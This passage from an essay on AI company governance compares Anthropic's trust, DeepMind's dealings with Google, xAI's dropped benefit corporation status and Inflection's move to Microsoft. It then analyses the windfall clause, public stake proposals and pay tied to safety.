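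Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". The Pentagon dispute was already costly, so a better test of the trust would be a case in which the founders thought the cost was too high. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who could refuse when commercial and public interests conflict. Under the current rules, the trustees could refuse only if the jointly approved director sided with their other three. They might still influence the company by replacing those three or resigning in protest, which would damage a company that sells itself on safety.

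Outsiders have had trouble assessing the trustees' power because Anthropic kept the trust agreement private. In 2024 the forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that such an agreement could easily leave the trustees without real power, even if its drafters didn't intend that. Bilanz reported on 22 October 2026, four weeks before the listing, that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. By then Anthropic had been asking the public to rely on the trust for more than three years. According to loops, a second private document, the voting agreement, might also bind the trustees to elect certain directors. loops thinks both agreements should be public.

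Privacy can help trustees raise objections candidly. Anthropic's trustees may already have objected with little publicity, as OpenAI's safety committee had before its chair testified in court. Anthropic could voluntarily provide similar evidence by reporting each year how often the trustees asked for information, whether the company refused, and whether the trustees objected to a release.

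## DeepMind, xAI and Inflection: protections refused, dropped or bypassed

OpenAI and Anthropic still have structures that limit their investors' power, but three other AI companies began with some protection for a public purpose and ended with little or none. DeepMind, a London research company, obtained safety promises when it sold itself to Google, then spent years asking for more independence. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation and gave up that status about a year later. Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, remained a benefit corporation, but its leaders and most of its staff left for Microsoft.

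### What DeepMind asked of Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for about £400m. According to press reports, Google agreed to set up an ethics board and not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2019 the magazine 1843 described a further document, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would give that board control of any AGI DeepMind built.

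If that report is right, the agreement went further than the AGI clause in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, because it would have taken control of AGI away from the company's owner, while the clause only kept AGI from an investor. But the companies never published the agreement, and Google never named the board's members. Like Ben & Jerry's, DeepMind had a promise from a company that now owned all its shares. Unless the founders had signed in their own names, nobody independent of Google could have sued over a breach.

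The founders then tried to change DeepMind's legal form. A Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), said they had considered a structure used by nonprofit groups because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were researching. In Britain, the usual structure for this is a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders and pays no dividends. In that form, DeepMind could still have licensed its work to Google, but Google could no longer have owned DeepMind through shares.

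Google replied that the idea made no sense after all the money it had put in. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 alone show that Google's group wrote off a £1.1bn debt. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and how Google applied it.

Google's refusal is easy to understand, since its directors would have been giving away a valuable division for nothing. The founders had much more leverage in January 2014, when Google still needed their agreement, but they obtained only promises about its conduct, with no votes and no right to appoint anyone. Afterwards they could only persuade Google or threaten to leave. *Book review*, a forum post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Suleyman as the leader most eager to press Google for an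 ethics and safety board. He left DeepMind before the talks ended.

### Who decides on safety at Google DeepMind

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, internal bodies must approve the response when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. These bodies include an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council.

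These councils probably understand the models better than any part-time director could, but Google's management can take back any authority they have. Management answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of shareholder votes. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, belongs to the board of a separate charity.

The 2014 promise about military use has been no more effective. Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter objecting to Google's contracts with armed forces, and in February 2025 Google dropped the exclusions from its principles. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke the 2014 promise, renegotiated it, or never made it as broadly as journalists reported.

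### How xAI dropped its status

Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, its purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment as a whole. The model act that most states follow uses the same phrase to define the general benefit that every benefit corporation must pursue, so xAI had committed itself only to the legal minimum, with no purpose specific to AI.

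The Decoder also reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's compliance every year. The model act requires an outside standard but no outside assessor.

xAI ended its benefit corporation status on 9 May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC reported in August 2025. At that time Musk's first lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit was still before a court. The two decisions do not conflict in law, because Musk's claims concerned a charity and xAI had never been one. But they sit awkwardly together.

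Nobody had to announce that xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status, and few people noticed. Fortune (2025) still named xAI alongside Anthropic as a company that had chosen that form in an article from May 2025. For fifteen months, xAI kept whatever reputation the status gave it, although it was no longer bound by the duty that came with it.

xAI faced few obstacles to dropping its benefit corporation status. Under the model act, on which Nevada based its law, this takes two-thirds of the votes in every class of shares, whereas Delaware has required only a majority since 2020. A two-thirds vote is a real obstacle for a listed company such as Etsy, with thousands of scattered shareholders, but xAI was private and its investors had bought in because of Musk. It needed their approval and a filing with the state. No official reviewed its reasons, and no trust or holder of a special class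 of shares could refuse. The OpenAI Foundation, in comparison, must give two attorneys general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission.

Gadinis (2026), in teaching slides that compare AI companies' legal forms, calls the choice of form "a governance signal". Such a signal is informative only if it is more burdensome for a company that doesn't mean it. xAI became a benefit corporation with some paperwork, so adopting the status was weak evidence of Musk's intentions. Dropping it may be stronger evidence, since the duty was so light that keeping it would also have been almost no burden.

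### From benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and in February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, absorbed them both. The developer of the Grok chatbot is now one division of a business with no special duty to the public. Whitehead, in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, describes that business shortly before its planned listing. Musk had moved SpaceX to Texas after a Delaware court struck down his pay package at Tesla, a decision that a higher court later reversed. Insiders' shares carry ten times the votes of ordinary ones and give Musk a clear majority. SpaceX also planned to use an exemption for controlled companies, which lets it do without an independent board.

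Musk can therefore make SpaceX more cautious than its investors would like, as Anthropic's founders can with their company. But SpaceX's caution depends on Musk's judgement alone, while at Anthropic seven people share the founders' vote and trustees with no stake elect some of the directors.

If xAI had kept its benefit corporation status until 2026, it probably would not have mattered much. The model act requires the same two-thirds vote when a benefit corporation merges into an ordinary company, and investors who were about to receive SpaceX shares had good reason to approve.

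### Inflection's people leave

Suleyman founded Inflection as a Delaware benefit corporation in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. In June 2023 it raised $1.3bn from backers that included Microsoft. AI Now Institute (2025), a research group critical of the large technology firms, recalls that Inflection then seemed to be one of several new challengers, along with OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 the institute left Inflection off its list of the market's main players.

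On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run a new consumer AI division and that Simonyan would be its chief scientist. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650m, nearly all of it for a licence to use its models and the rest for its promise not to sue over the hiring. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

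Microsoft did not buy Inflection, so there was no merger for shareholders to approve and the certificate of incorporation did not change. Inflection's directors had to weigh the public benefit when they granted the licence, but they could reasonably have concluded that $650m was better than a lawsuit against people who were leaving anyway. That duty stayed with Inflection, but most of what matters at a young AI company is what its staff know. After the move, the same researchers could develop the same models for Microsoft, whose directors owe no such duty.

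Microsoft had made a similar offer to OpenAI's employees four months earlier, which gave them the leverage to bring Sam Altman back. Inflection's leaders did not resist. Benefit corporation status was supposed to hold them to the mission, but they left, including one who had spent years asking Google for an ethics board.

Large technology firms have other ways to direct a start-up without buying it. Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* examines two, venture investments and the cloud services that smaller companies use to train their models. Microsoft already had a stake in Inflection when it hired the team.

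In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked past the deal's legal form and decided that the hiring and the licence together amounted to a merger. It cleared the merger because it saw no serious threat to competition. It had no reason to examine what became of Inflection's public benefit, and no other authority was responsible for doing so.

A trust like Anthropic's might have helped a little. Trustees could have elected directors who refused the licence or insisted that safety conditions go with the models. But they could not have made anyone stay, and neither could OpenAI's board.

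### Does conduct differ by legal form?

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity. Comparing their legal structures with their actions, she finds that their behaviour converges despite their different structures. She writes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest.

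She attributes this to the cost of the work. OpenAI lost about $5bn in 2024 on revenue of $3.7bn. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26bn on revenue of $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026. A company that cannot pay for its computers has to keep investors willing to pay for them, whatever its certificate of incorporation requires.

Lévesque's account fits the removal of OpenAI's profit cap very well, but it is too strong as a claim about every conflict. Anthropic refused terms that the Pentagon wanted and lost government business as a result, and OpenAI's safety committee has twice asked for a model to be delayed. Her account also fits Google less well, because Google can fund its AI research from advertising revenue and needs no new investors. If Google behaves like the other two, the need to raise money cannot be the whole cause. Competition is a more likely common factor. In Mallaby's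 book, as quoted in *Book review*, Hassabis says of the months after ChatGPT's release, "This is wartime".

### Grading the companies' safety practices

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies in which twelve companies explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

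The widest gaps were in governance. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%, and only three other companies mentioned anything similar. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. The special structures at OpenAI and Anthropic at least settle who appoints the directors, but a policy that only requires directors to "consider" a pause gives them nothing definite to enforce.

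Anthropic's first place is some evidence that its structure goes with better policies. But the scores measure what companies wrote down, and Stelling and colleagues caution that practice may differ. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear explanation.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition gave no company more than a C+, and its evaluators concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, as WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported. None of their corporate structures prevented this. Anthropic is a benefit corporation with a trust, OpenAI is a benefit corporation under a foundation, and the other two are ordinary listed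 companies.

The index's overall grades are less useful for comparing legal forms because company structure is one of the indicators. A company may earn a better grade partly for having a trust or a controlling nonprofit, so using the grade to show that such structures improve conduct would be partly circular.

The evidence on lobbying is unflattering to Anthropic, despite its strong governance structure. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a December 2026 commentary, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been quietly promoting. Under the bill, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single federal court of an imminent danger. Each order would expire after 45 days, and the bill would cancel most of the main state laws on AI safety. The bill would still create a dedicated federal power to stop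 training, so it is not simply an attempt to escape regulation, but a company that put safety first might have been expected to ask for a power that is easier to use. Wiblin also has complaints about OpenAI and Google DeepMind from the same few weeks.

### Levers for people outside

In *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), which summarises the study, Lévesque expects a stock-market listing to weaken the companies' incentive to put mission above profit but give campaigners new ways to hold them to their commitments. One is securities law. If a listed company told investors that a safety committee reviews every model when the committee had seen only half of them, investors who lost money when the truth came out could sue, and so could the federal securities regulator. Such a claim would be far easier to bring than one over the duty to balance interests.

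Securities law has a drawback as a safeguard because it protects people who buy shares. Companies are liable for misdescribing their safety work but not for doing too little of it, so cautious lawyers will advise them to promise less. Anthropic already warns investors about decisions that put its mission first.

She also expects more shareholder activism. Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote and make management respond in public, but they are unlikely to win where founders hold most of the votes, as they do at Alphabet, Anthropic and SpaceX.

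Fan and Nguyen, who compared OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose instead that corporate law should require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The proposal's main attraction is that xAI could not have dropped such a duty by a shareholder vote. But a committee whose members owe their seats to a controlling founder might still do little. Wiblin puts more faith in staff who object and journalists who investigate, because he thinks companies are afraid of losing the people they need. The OpenAI and Inflection cases support him on the power of staff, though both times staff used it to follow their leaders.

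### What so few companies can show

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and each has its own legal arrangement, so there are few cases to compare. Fried and Reiter took their third example of mission guardians from outside AI, using an ice-cream maker. Anthropic came first among the twelve companies scored in the study by Stelling and colleagues, but it would have had a one in twelve chance of doing so if the scores had been random.

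Suppose 30% of ordinary AI companies would keep a costly safety promise, and 60% of those with a protected mission would. A researcher would need about 40 companies of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting even this very large difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Studying more companies would not remove the selection problem, which also affects studies of foundation-owned firms. People who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust and to write a careful safety policy, so Anthropic's founders might have written the same policy inside an ordinary corporation. Failures can also mislead. Whitehead recalls that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. That does not show that the criteria were useless, since banks that did not meet them might have failed sooner.

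A single case can still refute a general claim. Inflection shows that benefit corporation status alone cannot keep a company's work under its founding duty. Google DeepMind shows that a laboratory can publish a safety framework without any special legal form. Neither case shows how much difference a legal structure makes on average, or whether a stronger one would have lasted.

Comparing a company before and after it changed legal form would control for some differences between founders, but companies tend to change form when their finances and competitors are changing too, as OpenAI did in 2025. xAI provides even less evidence, because it dropped its benefit corporation status only six months after launching its first chatbot.

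## The windfall clause: a promise to share extreme profits

DeepMind's founders had little leverage left by the time they asked Google for more independence. The windfall clause is a contract for AI companies to sign much earlier, while enormous profits still look unlikely. A company that signs it promises to give away a rising share of any profits that are very large relative to the world economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with a threshold of perhaps $1tn a year. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the details in *The Windfall Clause* at Oxford University, with OpenAI among their funders. OpenAI's profit cap is similar, but it limited what each investor could receive, whereas the clause takes a share of the company's profit.

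### The brackets and a $2tn profit

The clause works like an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues compare a company's annual profit before tax with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Their rates are only illustrative. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* projects world output of about $126.3tn for the year. The table applies the rates to a company that earns $2tn.

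| Profit as a share of world output | In 2026 dollars | Rate | Owed on a $2tn profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $126bn | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126bn to $1.26tn | 1% | $11bn |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26tn to $12.6tn | 20% | $147bn |
| Above 10% | Over $12.6tn | 50% | 0 |

The company would owe about $159bn, or 8% of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so earning more always leaves the company better off. The thresholds also rise with world output, so if AI doubled that output, a company would owe nothing on its first $253bn of profit.

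No company has come close to the 20% bracket. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output, and Saudi Aramco was the only company that would have owed anything. The small payments in the 1% bracket would give the body that receives the money time to learn how to spend it. If the company later argued that it never meant the promise to be binding, the payments would also be evidence that it did.

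Even $159bn a year would be only about $19 per person worldwide. That could do a great deal for the poorest people, but it would not replace anyone's wages.

### Why directors may sign

A Delaware company may give money to charity if its directors believe the gift serves the company, and courts rarely question that belief. The gift must also be reasonable. Courts use the limit on tax deductions for company gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. In the one Delaware case that O'Keefe and colleagues found on this point, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum. The parties valued the gift at between 7% and 17% of the company's net income.

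Under the illustrative rates, the payment would exceed a tenth of profit once annual profit passed about $2.4tn. But the legal argument for the clause does not depend on the size of the payment, because courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at about $100m. He later made more than $5.3bn from them. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them.

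The main example in *The Windfall Clause* is a company with a 1% chance of earning $5tn a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of $268tn. If it earned that much, it would owe $488bn a year. Discounting at 10% a year, the paper puts the expected cost of the promise in 2019 at $649m, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The paper discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of waiting. The standard method, which divides by 1.1, gives about $1.1bn, but either sum is small for a large technology company.

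The cost rises quickly as the windfall becomes more likely. If a company had a 10% chance of earning $2tn a year from 2036, the promise would cost about $67bn today, at the 2026 thresholds and the same discount rate. An ordinary board would find a gift of that size much harder to justify as serving the company. The directors of a benefit corporation, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, could justify it more easily because they may openly weigh the public benefit.

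### Why a company might agree

A company would get the benefits of signing immediately and pay much later, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill among customers and to recruit more easily among researchers who care about the social effects of their work. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. Such companies may differ in other ways, so signing the clause would probably lower wages by much less.

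Signing may also protect a company from heavy taxes or seizure. If one company earned trillions while many people lost their jobs, politicians would be under pressure to do either, but they might treat a company more gently if it had already promised to share. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, tried to share its profits for similar reasons after making huge sums from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22m and $109m in 2015 money. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

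The companies most willing to sign are likely to be those that least expect to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point to reassure companies that signing would not look like a boast about future profits. It also makes a signature weak evidence that the public will ever receive anything. They consider the project urgent because a company that expects a windfall has little reason to promise to share it.

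### Who could enforce the promise

The company would sign the contract with a distributor, a body set up to receive the money and spend it for the public good. The distributor could sue if the company did not pay, but the people it was meant to help could sue only if the contract gave them that right.

English and American courts generally do not enforce a simple promise to make a gift, so lawyers would have to show that the company received something in return or make the promise binding another way. The forum post *England & Wales & Windfalls* finds that English and Delaware law are similar but differ in ways that could make a clause harder to enforce in the United Kingdom.

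Another post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, considers what an English court could award if a company broke the promise. If the court ordered the company to pay what it owed, the company would gain nothing by refusing. But if the court awarded only what the promise was worth when it was signed, a company that owed hundreds of billions a year might have to make only a single payment of about $1bn. An open refusal to pay should be the easier case, because courts usually try to put the injured party where it would have been if the promise had been kept.

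Any company that owed a large sum would also be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the contract require the company to pay the distributor's legal fees and to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

### Ways to escape it

Some ways of avoiding the clause are easy to prevent. A company might book its profits in a subsidiary, but the contract can count the profits of the whole group. It might also try to pay the money to shareholders first, but a binding clause would create a debt, and the law allows dividends only from what remains after debts.

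Selling the profitable business to a company that has not signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale would not save the company money, because the sale price would itself count as profit. They are right about a business that is already earning a windfall. At a 10% discount rate, a business that earns $2tn a year forever is worth $20tn. Selling it would put the whole gain into one year, and the company would owe about $6tn. If it kept the business, its payments would have a present value of $1.6tn.

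An early sale could avoid the promise, however. Suppose the owners privately think a research unit will succeed, and sell it for $100bn to a company in which they also own shares. The gain is below the first threshold, so they owe nothing. The researchers could also leave, as most of Inflection's staff did for Microsoft, and the promise would stay with their old company.

A company can also keep its profit low by spending its revenue. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first nine months of 2026, yet its offering price in November implied a value of about $1.4tn. A clause based on profit would have required no payment. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payment on market value, since shareholders would object if managers tried to lower that value. A company might then owe money while making no profit, but it could pay in new shares.

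Renegotiation may be the most serious weakness, because the company and the distributor can change the contract whenever both agree. Microsoft and OpenAI dropped the AGI clause this way, although it was supposed to protect the public. A distributor that relied on the company for money or board members might accept a smaller share. An independent charity would be harder to persuade, because charity law restricts what it may give up. Even so, OpenAI's nonprofit surrendered its claim to profits above the caps.

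### What it does about risk

The clause would have no effect on the hypothetical early release, which earns $10bn, far below the first threshold. Even if the company were so profitable that the whole $10bn fell in the 20% bracket, investors would keep $8bn. They would then accept any risk of disaster below 1.6%, instead of 2%. The highest acceptable risk for everyone together is about 0.18%.

The clause also pays only if the company does well. If the disaster happened, the company would have no profits and the victims would get nothing from the clause. The distributor would also have no say over the release. O'Keefe and colleagues state that the clause shares the profits of advanced AI but not control over it, and even the version that pays in shares would use non-voting shares.

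They also want signatories always to have a reason to earn more, so that the clause does not discourage innovation. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, see that kind of incentive as the source of the danger. They argue that developing advanced AI in a growth-based economy is likely to increase social, environmental and existential risks, and propose treating AI as a commons. The early-release example supports their view of the incentive, but their remedy would require changing far more than one contract.

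### Could it speed up a race?

If the winner has promised to share extreme profits, governments and staff may worry less about who wins, and a company may feel entitled to move faster. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a similar problem, moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly elsewhere. They accept that it could happen but still think the clause is worthwhile.

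The forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers, who would gain wealth and power that would otherwise go to shareholders, and so would have more reason to race. One commenter disputed that the chief executive would control the money. Another suggested letting shareholders decide where it goes, in proportion to their holdings. The post's author agreed that this would improve the chief executive's incentives, but pointed out that shareholders who already give to charity could reduce their other gifts by the same amount. An independent distributor seems better, because neither managers nor shareholders would control it.

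The main reply to the race objection is that sharing makes winning less valuable compared with losing, so companies have less reason to cut corners. Suppose two companies are competing for a profit of $2tn, and one can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60% by skipping some tests. Skipping them is worth $200bn to it on average without the clause and $184bn with it, a reduction too small to persuade a company to run the tests. Rival companies could reduce the incentive further by promising each other part of the profit, but that might break competition law.

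Investors might also prefer companies that have not signed, which would give less public-spirited companies more money to compete. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in shares and letting later investors buy shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. But if new shares are exempt from the cost, a start-up can keep issuing them until the original shares are 1% of the total, and the promise becomes almost worthless. If new shares bear part of the cost, signatories are still less attractive to investors, though only modestly, since the cost is 8% of profits in a very successful outcome. Low rates make the clause cheap to sign and limit the harm it could do, but they also limit the good.

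### The Windfall Trust and public stakes

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. The closest arrangements are Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and the pledges by Anthropic's founders to give away most of their shares.

The clause has inspired a plan for a Windfall Trust, published by the Future of Life Institute. The trust would be a fund belonging to all of humanity, with everyone entitled to a share from birth. A small part of the wealth that AI creates would start the fund. A talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on future technologies, says windfall donations would go to the trust. Designing the trust before anyone has a windfall makes sense, but it still needs a company to promise it money.

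Politicians have been more interested in company shares. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in their own stock. According to Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?*, a publicly owned fund would hold the shares for all Americans. Sanders argues that the public deserves them because AI companies built their products from books, art, research and other human work. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) puts the fund at $7tn.

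President Trump has also spoken of giving the public a stake, and people in the industry have discussed 1% to 5%, according to Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan*. In April OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund". In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

A stake pays the public something at every level of profit, whereas the clause pays almost nothing until profits are extraordinary. The table ignores tax and assumes that the company pays out all its profit.

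| Annual profit | Windfall clause | 5% public stake | 50% public stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | 0 | $5bn | $50bn |
| $500bn | $4bn | $25bn | $250bn |
| $1tn | $9bn | $50bn | $500bn |
| $2tn | $159bn | $100bn | $1tn |
| $5tn | $759bn | $250bn | $2.5tn |

The 5% stake brings in more than the clause until annual profit reaches about $1.6tn. It would also have value immediately, since the government could sell the shares.

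TechRadar's *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* reports that Sanders's shares would also carry votes. The government could therefore try to stop a dangerous release, but it might not want to, because it would also receive half the profit of the companies it regulates. In the early-release example, half of the investors' expected gain would be $2.5bn, and the government would have to put its citizens' safety ahead of that money.

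Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* compares these ideas with Norway's oil fund, which manages more than $2tn. Economists it cites warn that the US government would have to borrow to create such a fund because it runs a deficit. A tax paid in shares would avoid the borrowing, but the fund would then depend on a few companies whose future profits are uncertain, whereas Norway invests its oil money in thousands of companies.

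These are all national schemes. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer a contract partly because it could send money to countries that have no AI companies and so could not tax the windfall themselves. A shorter first version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), concedes that taxation "might be overall preferable", but says that persuading a few companies is easier than winning a political majority. By 2026 an American president and a socialist senator both wanted the public to own part of the AI companies, which weakens that argument.

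### Pay and returns that depend on safety

The clause shares profit after a company has made it. Other contracts would tie pay or investors' returns to how safely the company made the profit. The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift proposes such contracts, including stock awards that shrink after accidents.

A penalty for accidents would not help in the early-release example, because the disaster already makes the shares worthless. The penalty has to depend on something observable beforehand, such as whether the company finished an agreed set of tests. If releasing the model without those tests cost investors $6bn, their expected gain of $5bn would become an expected loss of $1bn, and they would prefer to wait. The contract could send the $6bn to a charity.

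People paid to meet a measure may neglect its purpose. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean, killed eleven people. Transocean still paid its executives safety bonuses for that year, because its rate of recorded incidents was low. An AI company that paid staff for having few incidents would give them a reason not to report any, and one that paid for test results would encourage them to train models to pass the tests. A bonus for testing before release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had not released the models involved.

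Outside assessors could reduce the problem by choosing the tests after the company finished training the model, and the company could hold back part of the pay for several years in case faults appeared later. That requires people who can check the company's account of its own work, and internal audit was a weak point in the policies Stelling and colleagues graded.

No leading AI company is publicly known to tie pay or investors' returns to the safety of its models. Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in cybersecurity, which concerns attacks on its systems more than dangers from its AI. A company could tie its executives' pay to model safety without asking investors to give up much. Investors would resist safety conditions on their returns, as they did OpenAI's profit cap, because a competitor could offer shares without such conditions.
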